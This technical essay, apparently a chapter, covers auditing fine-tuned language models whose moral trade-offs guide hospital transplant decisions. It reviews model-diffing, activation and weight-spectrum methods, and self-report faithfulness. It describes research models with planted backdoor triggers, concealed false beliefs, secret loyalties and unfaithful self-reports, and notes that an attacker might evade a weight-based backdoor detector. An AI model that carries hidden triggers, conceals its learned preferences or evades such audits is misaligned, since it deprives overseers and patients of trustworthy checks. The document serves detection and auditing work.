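A logistic model can't separate how much an attribute counts from how consistently the audited model acts on it. As Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, the data let us estimate only the product of each coefficient and a common scale factor.

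Allison shows how this can mislead, using the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each published article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, and the difference was significant on the usual test. But the women's coefficients were smaller for every attribute, as they would be if unmeasured influences mattered more in women's careers. When Allison allowed for a common scale difference, the difference in the effect of publishing was no longer significant.

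An auditor can use the same test on two versions of a model:

1. Fit a model in which every attribute weight in the new version equals the old weight multiplied by one common factor.
2. Fit a second model in which each weight can change freely.
3. Take the log-likelihood of each, a measure of how well it fits the answers, and double the difference.
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of attributes. A large value means that at least one exchange rate has changed.

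In the original example, the weight of youth stayed the same and the weight of a dependent tripled, so scaling both weights by the same factor can't explain the difference. A reversal like Gemini's can't be a change of scale either, because multiplying a weight by a positive number never changes its sign.

The test can't show which weight moved. Weights of 0.40 and 0.60 could mean that dependents now count three times as much, or equally that the model became three times as decisive while youth lost two-thirds of its importance. Allison found no foolproof way to choose between such explanations, because any choice requires assuming that some attribute's importance stayed constant. Both explanations give the same trade-off between the attributes, with one dependent worth fifteen years of age.

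A change of scale still belongs in the audit report because it alters some patients' chances if the hospital's software draws an answer at random instead of always showing the likelier one.

Such changes may be common. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked 22 models about dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. Newer releases from most providers chose the rule-breaking option less often than older ones, whose choices were closer to an even split. This result doesn't show whether the newer models are more decisive in general or give the rules more moral weight.

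### Changes confined to one group, language or format

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Singh compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 maths questions and found their scores 0.58 points apart. But on 9.1% of the questions the first version was wrong and the second was right, and on 8.5% the reverse was true. In a kidney audit, the weight given to having a dependent could rise by 0.20 in English files and fall by 0.20 in Spanish ones, and a test that pooled equal numbers of both would find no change.

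The remedy is to add a version × attribute × subgroup term to the choice model. With two subgroups of equal size, detecting a difference between their changes takes about four times as many answers as detecting an overall change of the same size. The auditor therefore has to pick a few subgroups in advance, and age groups are an obvious choice. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a stroke-triage system whose update looks beneficial overall but alters transfer recommendations for patients over 75.

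Language may also affect how a model weighs attributes. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that models ranked moral priorities in much the same order across language conditions (an average correlation of 0.88) but judged more leniently in Chinese. The similar rankings are mildly reassuring, but they don't show how much more one priority counts than another. A ranking can stay the same even if the rate at which a model trades one attribute for another triples.

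The most striking hidden change was detectable only with reasoning switched off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The share of answers that avoided self-interest was 30 points lower in the model trained on harmful advice when reasoning was off, but only 1 point lower, which is within the noise, when it was on. The questions were about the model's own conduct, not about patients, but a hospital that might turn reasoning off should test both settings.

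If a model almost always gives the same answer when asked the same question again, the auditor can count the recommendations that the update reverses instead of fitting coefficients. If the update changes the recommendation in ten of 60 pairs, and nine of those changes favour the patient with more dependents, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The auditor can also list the ten pairs so that a doctor can check whether they have anything else in common.

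### Choosing what to compare against

The hospital should choose a comparator based on what it wants to know. It should compare the adapted model with the base model to find out whether its own fine-tuning changed the moral weights, and with the last approved version to find out whether the latest update changed them. It needs only the declared weights to check whether the current weights are acceptable.

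Auditors who compare a fine-tuned model only with its base model can mistake an effect of fine-tuning in general for an effect of the training data. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, and the version trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62%. The harmful advice seems to have lowered refusals by 25 points when compared with the unmodified model, but by 16 when compared with the version trained on correct advice. The test had only 35 requests, so neither figure is precise. A hospital that suspects its committee's past decisions could likewise train a second adapter on the same cases with corrected labels and compare the two adapters.

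The most recent version is often not the one the committee last approved. Suppose the hospital compares each update with the previous version and accepts any that moves the exchange rate by less than 3 years. Four updates that each add 2 years would all pass, and together they would raise the exchange rate for a dependent from 12 years to 20. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the committee approved and with the declared range.

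The hospital can compare a new version with the approved one only while it can still run the approved one. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version name that stays tied to a fixed model. Only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

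A hospital that rents its model should run the full set of test pairs on the day of approval and save every answer, prompt and setting. If the vendor later withdraws that version, the hospital can compare new answers with the saved ones. But it can't run new cases on the old version or check how much of any difference comes from changes in the vendor's servers.

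## Searching for changes that no test was written for

A planned test measures only the attributes it varies. The vendor's update could leave the exchange rate between age and dependents unchanged but make the model favour patients whose notes mention regular visitors. An audit built around age, drinking and dependents would miss this because none of its invented patients has visitors. Varying more attributes helps, but a transplant file contains too many to vary them all. For forty yes-or-no details, such as whether a patient is married or needs an interpreter, the choice model needs 40 more terms, and another 780 if any two details might matter in combination.

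To search for changes that no test was written for, the auditor runs both versions of the model on material that wasn't designed to test a particular suspicion, collects the differences and looks for what they have in common. The result is a lead, which may turn out to be wrong. The differences the auditor can collect depend on access. Anyone with an account can compare answers, and some vendors also return logits or probabilities. Comparing activations or parameters requires the model's files.

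### Comparing answers

The simplest search uses a third language model as a reader. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built one that works as follows:

1. Send the same 1,000 prompts to both versions. Theirs came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have the reader list the differences between each pair of answers.
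3. Group similar differences by software, and have the reader summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives shorter answers".
4. Show a judge, also a language model, the answers to 500 fresh prompts. For each pair, the judge decides whether the hypothesis fits one version more than the other, or neither.

The last step gives two numbers. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour at all, and accuracy is the share of those in which the version the hypothesis predicted shows it. Kempf and colleagues tried the search on a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 pairs), so an auditor who discarded rare differences would have missed the most important one.

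They compared this search with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into a small number of features that people can often label. A single model reads both sets of answers, and the software picks the features that activate more often on one set. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model wrote more useful descriptions. For two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it described the newer one as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

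Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. They picked up real side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers and more invented facts. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the WildChat prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and that it seldom did so even on those, so methods that read only its answers had little to detect.

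A moral weight is hidden in much the same way, because it shows only when two patients compete for something. A hospital should therefore search with its own case files, including many close calls, rather than with general chat. The reader also has to see the files, because the answers in any one case may differ only in whether they pick Patient A or Patient B, and the reason lies in what the reversed cases share. If an update reverses 30 of 1,000 recommendations, the auditor can give the reader those 30 files and 30 that did not change, and ask what distinguishes the two groups.

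*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* shows how much a search's success depends on the size of the change. Its search groups prompts by topic, proposes one difference per topic from about 20 pairs of answers, and then tests each proposal on other prompts, using a judge who isn't told which model wrote which answer. The researchers used a hidden instruction to give a Gemini model one of 36 personas, and ran the search four times for each. The search recovered the persona in all 144 runs, and in 65% of topics on average, although none of those topics was about the persona.

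But a persona instruction affects almost every answer, and real modifications were harder to detect. On one set of 135 topics, 108 proposed differences passed the blind test when one model had been trained extensively on reasoning, but only about 41 passed when an edit had changed some of the model's factual knowledge. An auditor can expect most proposed differences to fail the test when the update is subtle.

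### Comparing logits

Two versions can give the same answer while one comes much closer to giving a different one. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these smaller shifts. For a text x and a token v, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ,new(x) − ℓᵥ,old(x)

where ℓᵥ is the logit of v as the next token. A positive value means that fine-tuning made v a stronger candidate. They recommend taking the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, listing the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each of the 30,000 positions, and counting how often each token makes the list. Most vocabularies have at least 100,000 tokens, so a token chosen at random would make it at no more than about 0.1% of positions.

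The hardest test involved a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to conceal those beliefs. In an earlier contest with a model of this kind, some teams of human auditors failed after tens of hours. One pass of Diff Mining over web text, with no questions about any particular belief, found tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the beliefs, was on the list at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%.

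This is impressive, but the tokens counted as "related to" a belief vary widely in how much they reveal about it. "Chocolate" reveals most of its belief. "Iron", "copper" and "sodium" suggest something about chemical elements, but not the belief that answers score better with atomic numbers in brackets. "Tech" suggests almost nothing. The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of 52, and the same output also contains "for", "in", "to" and a run of digits.

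The results also depend on the choice of text. One belief was about using colour words in Spanish answers, and colours appeared only when Kocher and colleagues switched to multilingual text. "Odds", the subject of another belief, appeared with school mathematics problems. A hospital would do better to use its own files than web pages.

A single ranked list mixes all the effects of training together, so Diff Mining has an optional second step, non-negative matrix factorisation. The software builds a large table M with one row for each position and one column for each token, keeps the biggest increases in each row and sets everything else to zero. It then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

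M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. Because no entry in H or W is negative, topics cannot cancel each other out. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, one topic collected baking words in English and Chinese, and another collected programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The auditor has to choose the number of topics.

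Counting tokens is a poor way to detect a changed exchange rate between moral considerations. Suppose an update raises the moral weight of dependents. The logit of "A" rises when Patient A has more children, and the logit of "B" rises when Patient B does. Over a balanced set of files, both letters would move up the token list, which might not include any words about children.

An auditor with paired files can use the same logits more directly. If the model answers with a single letter at temperature 1, the gap between the two letters' logits is exactly the quantity u in the choice model. The shift toward Patient A in file x is then

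D(x) = (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)new − (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)old

Sorting the files by D puts the most affected cases at the two ends of the list, where a reader can look for what they share. A shift in u from −2 to −1.5 raises Patient A's chance only from 12% to 18%. Comparing single answers would probably miss this change, but it is visible in D. Log probabilities can replace logits because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the method also works on some rented models.

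This suggested use of D still needs testing on models with known changes. It also fails when a model reasons at length before answering, because the final logits then depend on what the model has just written.

### Comparing activations

An auditor who has the files can compare the old and new models' activations, the signals inside the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtract the old activations from the new ones halfway through the network, and average the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. Each average is a list of numbers, which they interpret in two ways. They insert it into the network during a neutral prompt and record which words become more likely.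 They also add a multiple of it to the new model's activations while the model answers everyday questions, which exaggerates whatever the training instilled. For example, a model trained on false baking facts then responds to a request for a joke with text about cakes.

They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a game with a secret word. One had learned a love of cats from training only on numbers. An agent running on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded its description from 1 to 5.

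| What the agent had | Identified the broad purpose (grade 2 or more) | Identified much of the detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These results look better than they are, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favoring baking whatever text it is given. The method detects this constant bias. When the researchers removed it from three models, all three became worse at predicting their training documents and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

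Training penalizes a constant lean when unrelated text is mixed in, because the lean then causes errors on part of the data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the signal considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. The models also absorbed the false facts less firmly, especially a small Llama model. Even so, a vendor who mixed data for ordinary engineering reasons could unintentionally hide the subject of the training. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining did better at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one, though they made that comparison on only one family of baking models.

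An adapter trained only on kidney decisions is very narrowly fine-tuned, so the lens would probably reveal its subject, which the hospital already knows. If the auditor compares two kidney adapters that differ only in how they weigh dependents, the shared subject cancels out. The remaining difference pushes toward A in some files and toward B in others, so averaging over unrelated text should mostly lose it. The method is more promising for finding undisclosed training material. If a triage tool's activations lean toward insurance claims, for example, the hospital has reason to ask the vendor why.

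In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) try to recover separate features instead of one average. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has one vector for the old model and one for the new, and the crosscoder must rebuild both models' activations from the few features active at any moment. The models share a feature if its two vectors are equally long, but fine-tuning may have introduced the feature if the new model's vector is much longer.

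Ordinary crosscoders overlook small changes, because a feature that appears rarely contributes little to the overall reconstruction, and common features take up the available places. Delta-Crosscoder adds a penalty for failing to explain the difference itself:

L = ‖Δ − (W_new − W_old)z‖²

Here Δ is the new activation minus the old one, z lists the active features, and the columns of W_new and W_old are each model's vectors. The method reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and only those features can reduce the penalty. It also trains on prompts followed by each model's own answers, where the effects of fine-tuning are strongest.

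Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with the same kinds of implanted behaviour as in the 33-model study. They counted a success only if strengthening or suppressing a recovered feature changed the model's behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the best older crosscoder on six. When they compared a model with an exact copy of itself, every feature's relative length stayed within 0.01 of the value for a shared feature, so the method produced no false differences.

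Auditors should test whether a feature found only in the fine-tuned model affects the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, warns that such a feature may have no effect. Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature the model already had, and current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one.

The cat-loving model is the weakest of the ten successes and the closest to a moral weight. Adjusting the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions, but a clear effect when the researchers asked the model for its favourite animal. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on this model. A preference that appears only when someone asks the model to choose seems harder to isolate than a false fact that affects its answers generally.

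### Comparing parameters

An auditor with the adapter file can inspect the update ΔW = BA without running the model at all. (The scaling factor α/r only stretches it.) Any such matrix breaks down into at most r simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a pattern in the incoming activation, and the matching u is the direction the adapter adds in response. The singular value σ is the strength of that response, and σ₁ is the largest singular value. Spectral analysis means studying the singular values.

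Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use it to look for adapters with a planted trigger, such as one that makes the model output "HACKED" whenever the text contains "cf". They compute five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)
- the concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
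- the entropy, which is high when the strengths are nearly equal
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest

A trigger with a fixed response is a simple rule, so one part tends to dominate the update. The researchers trained a logistic classifier on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. It then correctly classified all the new adapters they tested, 50 of each kind per family.

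The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but the true false-alarm rate for a given model family could still be as high as about 6%, which would be a nuisance on a site with thousands of adapters. It also needs several hundred labelled adapters for each new family, and an attacker who knew the method might evade it by spreading the trigger over more parts. It is still very attractive as a quick check for this kind of sabotage, but it can't find a changed moral weight on its own.

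Take an adapter that raises the moral weight of a dependent, and reverse the sign of every number in B. The update becomes −ΔW. All five statistics stay exactly the same. But for a small update the effect on the moral weight reverses, so the new adapter lowers it. More generally, if G is a table of how much the moral weight β₂ responds to a small change in each parameter, then

change in β₂ ≈ the sum of Gᵢⱼ × ΔWᵢⱼ over all entries

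The size of ΔW only limits how large this sum can be. A large update can leave β₂ unchanged if its positive and negative contributions cancel, while a much smaller update that aligns with G can change β₂ a lot. An auditor who had G could estimate the change directly from the adapter file. But obtaining G means running the model on pairs of patients who differ in dependents, so the auditor must already suspect a change involving dependents.

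In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested how well size and shape identify what an adapter learned. Using identical training settings, Paul trained some adapters to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul reports results as AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot with six adapters, size gave an AUC of 0.275, worse than guessing, while shape separated the two groups perfectly.

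So shape can help identify the purpose of training, but only if the auditor already has labelled examples of each purpose. A hospital would need a library of adapters known to raise the weight given to dependents, others known to lower it, and the same for every other attribute. Even then, a classifier trained on that library might not work on adapters made by a different technique. When Paul tested a classifier on such adapters, which had left the model unable to produce coherent text, the classifier rated all of them healthier than any adapter of the kind it had learned to flag.

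*Watch the Weights* (2025) suggests a better use of the same decomposition. It takes the strongest directions of the parameter difference at each layer and monitors how the fine-tuned model's activations line up with them as it processes text. A rank-8 adapter has only eight such directions per matrix, so instead of trying to interpret the matrix, an auditor could read the patient files that activate each direction most strongly and look for a common detail. Diff Interpretation Tuning also starts from parameters, but it trains a model to describe its own changes in words, so its output is a self-report.

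### Has anyone searched for a changed trade-off?

The models in these experiments mostly had false facts, odd beliefs, secret words or planted triggers. Each gives a search something to find, such as a subject that appears where it doesn't belong. An altered exchange rate introduces no new subject, because the model was already discussing age and children.

How researchers build test models also affects how easily others can audit them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had an agent investigate each model. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone, and in 58% with its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to complete.

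Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on some of those models, but left it at roughly 34% on comparable models trained on demonstrations. An adapter trained on a committee's past decisions also learns from demonstrations, so this pattern is discouraging, although comparing two versions of a model might work better than examining one at a time, as these tools did.

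*How to train your model organism* (2026) also links training to ease of auditing in models trained on medical questions, though only by correlation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on behaviours that arise naturally.

Studies that do concern values start from prepared questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers that mixed two groups' opinions in varying proportions. The models' answers moved toward the more common opinion, even on questions not covered in training. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) used 80 prepared scenarios to measure how much more intentional models judge harmful side effects to be than helpful ones, and found a larger gap in three fine-tuned models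 than in the original versions. Both studies show that training can change a model's values, but the researchers knew in advance which values to examine.

*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) comes closest to a test on an altered trade-off. Ji trained small, purpose-built models to choose between a workshop that a group had promised to run and another that would help more people. The model's last step scores each option as the number of people helped plus a bonus for any promise. The bonus was about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, so an ordinary promise counted as much as helping about 12 people. Ji then reduced the bonuses to 2.5 and 4.5, and compared this with random changes of the same size to the same two numbers. The table counts a choice only if the model made it regardless of which option came first.

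| Version | Kept an ordinary promise when breaking it would help 1–2 more people | Broke an ordinary promise to help 3–6 more people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Both bonuses reduced | 91.7% | 100% |
| Random changes of equal size | 56.7% | 47.5% |

The deliberate edit changed the exchange rate and left the model's answers to factual questions as accurate as before. The random edits moved the parameters just as far but had quite different effects, which supports the point about size. The table also shows that a search would have missed the deliberate change if it had used only cases in which breaking the promise helped one or two more people, because the original and edited versions did not differ on those cases.

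But Ji didn't have to search for the trade-off, because the model kept it in two labelled numbers. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find such a change in an ordinary language model. Until somebody tests this, a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the moral weights are unchanged.

A hospital or vendor can make that evidence stronger by planting a change and checking whether the search finds it. Dickerson and colleagues needed only a small set of human decisions to change what their models favoured. An engineer could train one adapter on such a set and another on the same cases with labels that favour, for example, married patients. The engineer would then give both to an auditor who doesn't know how they differ. If the search misses a preference that counts as much as ten years of age, it would probably miss one that counts as much as five. As with a planned test, the auditor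 should also compare the old version with itself to count the false leads.

### Turning a lead into a finding

Suppose the search produces the hypothesis that the new version favours patients whose notes mention regular visitors. This needs testing on fresh files, but passing that test isn't enough to confirm it, because a wrong description can still predict the difference well. In the persona experiments in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, hypotheses that correctly named the persona separated the two models with an average AUC of 0.96. Those that missed it, often by describing a related trait, still reached 0.90. Patients with visitors are also more likely to have children, and their notes may be longer, so either of these could explain the pattern as well as the visitors could.

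The auditor therefore has to vary the suspected attribute and hold the rest still. The auditor takes files that played no part in the search and makes copies that differ only in whether a nurse recorded visitors. Each copy without visitors should contain a neutral sentence of the same length, so that longer notes can't explain the result. A separate set of copies varies the number of dependents and never mentions visitors. Both versions of the model then judge all the copies against the same rival patients. The auditor compares the two versions as for any planned attribute, correcting for the number of leads tested.

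If the new version has a coefficient of 0.12 for visitors and 0.40 for a decade of youth, mentioning visitors counts as much as being three years younger. If the old version's coefficient for visitors was close to zero and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the auditor has a finding. The hospital can check the record's lists of allowed and barred attributes, but visitors will probably be on neither. If the visitors coefficient is close to zero in both versions but the dependents coefficient has risen, the search found a real change but attributed it to the wrong attribute, and the exchange rate between dependents and age is the one to report.

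## Asking the model which weights it uses

An auditor could skip the test pairs and ask the model how many years of age one dependent counts for. Asking takes almost no effort, works on a rented model, and gets an answer in the unit the ethics committee uses. The answer is a self-report, a model's own statement of which attributes it weighs and how heavily. Researchers call a self-report faithful if it matches what the model does.

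People also find it hard to say which weights they use. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews with people who had just decided a series of kidney transplant cases. Many said that giving each attribute a weight came closest to how they had decided, but they could state only relative weights, not precise ones. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. A model trained on a lot of writing about transplant ethics could likewise describe a respectable policy that it doesn't follow.

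### One hundred characters with random tastes

Checking a self-report requires a case where the researcher knows the right answer and the model can't guess it. Plunkett and colleagues created 100 such cases in *Self-Interpretability*. In each, a fictional shopper chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. The options had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew each attribute's weight at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

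The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training data. They then had the models make new choices and recovered the learned weights by logistic regression. In separate conversations, they asked each model to consider a choice but state only how heavily it weighed each attribute, so the model could not infer the answer from its earlier choices.

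The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Self-reports with learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's answers with the trained model's learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Self-reports with learned weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
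| Self-reports on 100 new characters, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Self-reports on 100 new characters, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The third row is the control. Fine-tuning didn't install the assigned weights perfectly, so a model might have kept some of its old assumption that people like high ceilings, in its choices and its answers. Its self-reports would then look accurate even if it had no self-knowledge. The original models had the same assumptions but none of the new preferences, and their answers were almost unrelated to the learned weights. The accuracy in the second row must therefore come from the fine-tuning.

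To train the models to report their weights accurately, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The resulting correlation approaches the best measured in people, about 0.80. The models also became more accurate about new characters whose tastes had not been trained into them, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. This test is closer to a hospital's situation, but common sense could explain more of the accuracy here, because the models probably relied on it both to choose and to report their weights.

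A correlation of 0.74 is still too low for an audit. If the learned weights were spread as widely as the assigned ones, predicting one of them from GPT-4o's self-report would typically miss by about 49 points before the extra training and 39 after it. Predicting zero every time would miss by about 58. On a scale from −100 to 100, an error of 39 points can easily make a preference look like an aversion, so the self-report can't show whether a dependent counts for as much as 10 to 15 years of age.

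The experiment also does not show how the models produced their answers. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call its controls strong but note that the models may have drawn on stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring their decisions, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues also raise. This matters for an audit because a stored description could stay the same when a later adapter changes the model's choices.

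### Acting on a preference without reporting it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with rank-8 LoRAs on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and assigned weights. But only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of reporting those preferences. The self-reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their actual preferences. Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain why.

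They then tuned the training of the largest model and compared two saved copies. In the earlier copy, the learned weights matched the assigned ones at 0.82, but the self-reports matched the learned weights at only 0.25. In the later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a self-report. A buyer who tested only the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed that the self-reports had gone from nearly useless to fairly accurate.

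Google's Gemma-4 models didn't show this delay. In 15 training runs, some adapters for the 31-billion-parameter version learned both to choose well and to report well, while every other adapter that chose well had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Qwen's early self-reports were much better when the model reasoned before answering, though the researchers tried this on only one training run.

How faithfully a model reports its learned preferences seems to depend on where in the network they are stored. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter one layer at a time, the later copy's choices and reports depended on layers five or six earlier in the network than the early copy's did. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced far more faithful self-reports than training all of them. One explanation is that a preference has to be stored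 early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. If so, an engineer who chooses which layers to adapt, perhaps to save memory, may also affect whether the model can describe its own moral weights.

### A test that ignores what the model says

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise faithful reporters without reading their reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was attached to the early copy and the other to the later copy. All 64 chose well. Adapters on the later copy had faithfulness scores above 0.9, and those on the early copy scored below 0.3.

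For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed when the model made a choice, and again when it reported its weights. They did this by turning the adapter up from zero to full strength in small steps and calculating each part's effect on the output. This gives two long lists of scores, a for choosing and b for reporting, which they compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

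The result is 1 if both tasks use the parts of the adapter in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful reporters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the faithful group, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful group.

The test can't yet assess a single model, though a self-report does deserve more trust if it comes from the same machinery as the choice. Scores varied widely within each group, and a score of 0.15 would be unremarkable in either. The faithful adapters were also all on the later copy and the unfaithful ones all on the early copy, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect other differences between the copies. Across 100 characters within the early copy alone, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only about 0.2.

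### Training a second adapter to describe the first

Instead of relying on the model's own ability to answer, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a second adapter to supply it. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each on data with a known effect.
2. Attach the same new adapter to every copy and train only that adapter, until each copy correctly describes its own fine-tuning.
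3. Attach the finished adapter to a fine-tuned model that played no part in the training, and ask the same question.

In each matrix, the combined model computes

h = (W₀ + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_D)x

where ΔWᵢ is the fine-tuning of copy i and ΔW_D is the shared second adapter. The question and ΔW_D are the same for every copy, so the combined models can give different correct answers only by drawing on ΔWᵢ.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies that each kept mentioning one topic, such as American basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code. They trained the second adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 by how close it came to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the second adapter and 1.21 without it, even though nobody typed the code. On models that had learned invented news stories, the method recovered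 the headline with an average grade of 4.22.

The adapters failed almost completely on kinds of models they were not trained on. The adapter trained on the topic models scored 1.25 on the news models, and the one trained on the news models scored 1.22 on the topic models. When the researchers trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five base models. An adapter of this kind might therefore reveal that a triage tool favours married patients, but not that the tool does so only for one insurer's patients.

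In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the training to hundreds of models in several categories. The models in one category follow simple decision rules, such as always buying the cheapest home, which come close to moral weights. With the resulting adapter, an automated investigator found the hidden behaviour in 59% of its runs on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the adapter often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have, especially on an unmodified base model. It is also worse at describing behaviours that the base model already had when the adapter was trained. It named two of these in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when later fine-tuning had added them. The adapter would therefore probably be worse at revealing a moral weight inherited from the developer than one the hospital added.

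Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that Goel and colleagues' method is fragile when the audited model's fine-tuning used different settings, such as another rank or learning rate. They created extra training examples by averaging pairs of fine-tuned models. On AuditBench, this raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%.

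All these models had planted behaviours. Yoshida and colleagues instead studied unintended changes in adapters they collected from Hugging Face. They asked each model whether its handling of harmful requests in a given category, such as fraud, had become safer, riskier or neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for adapters not used in the training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
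|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Standard second adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
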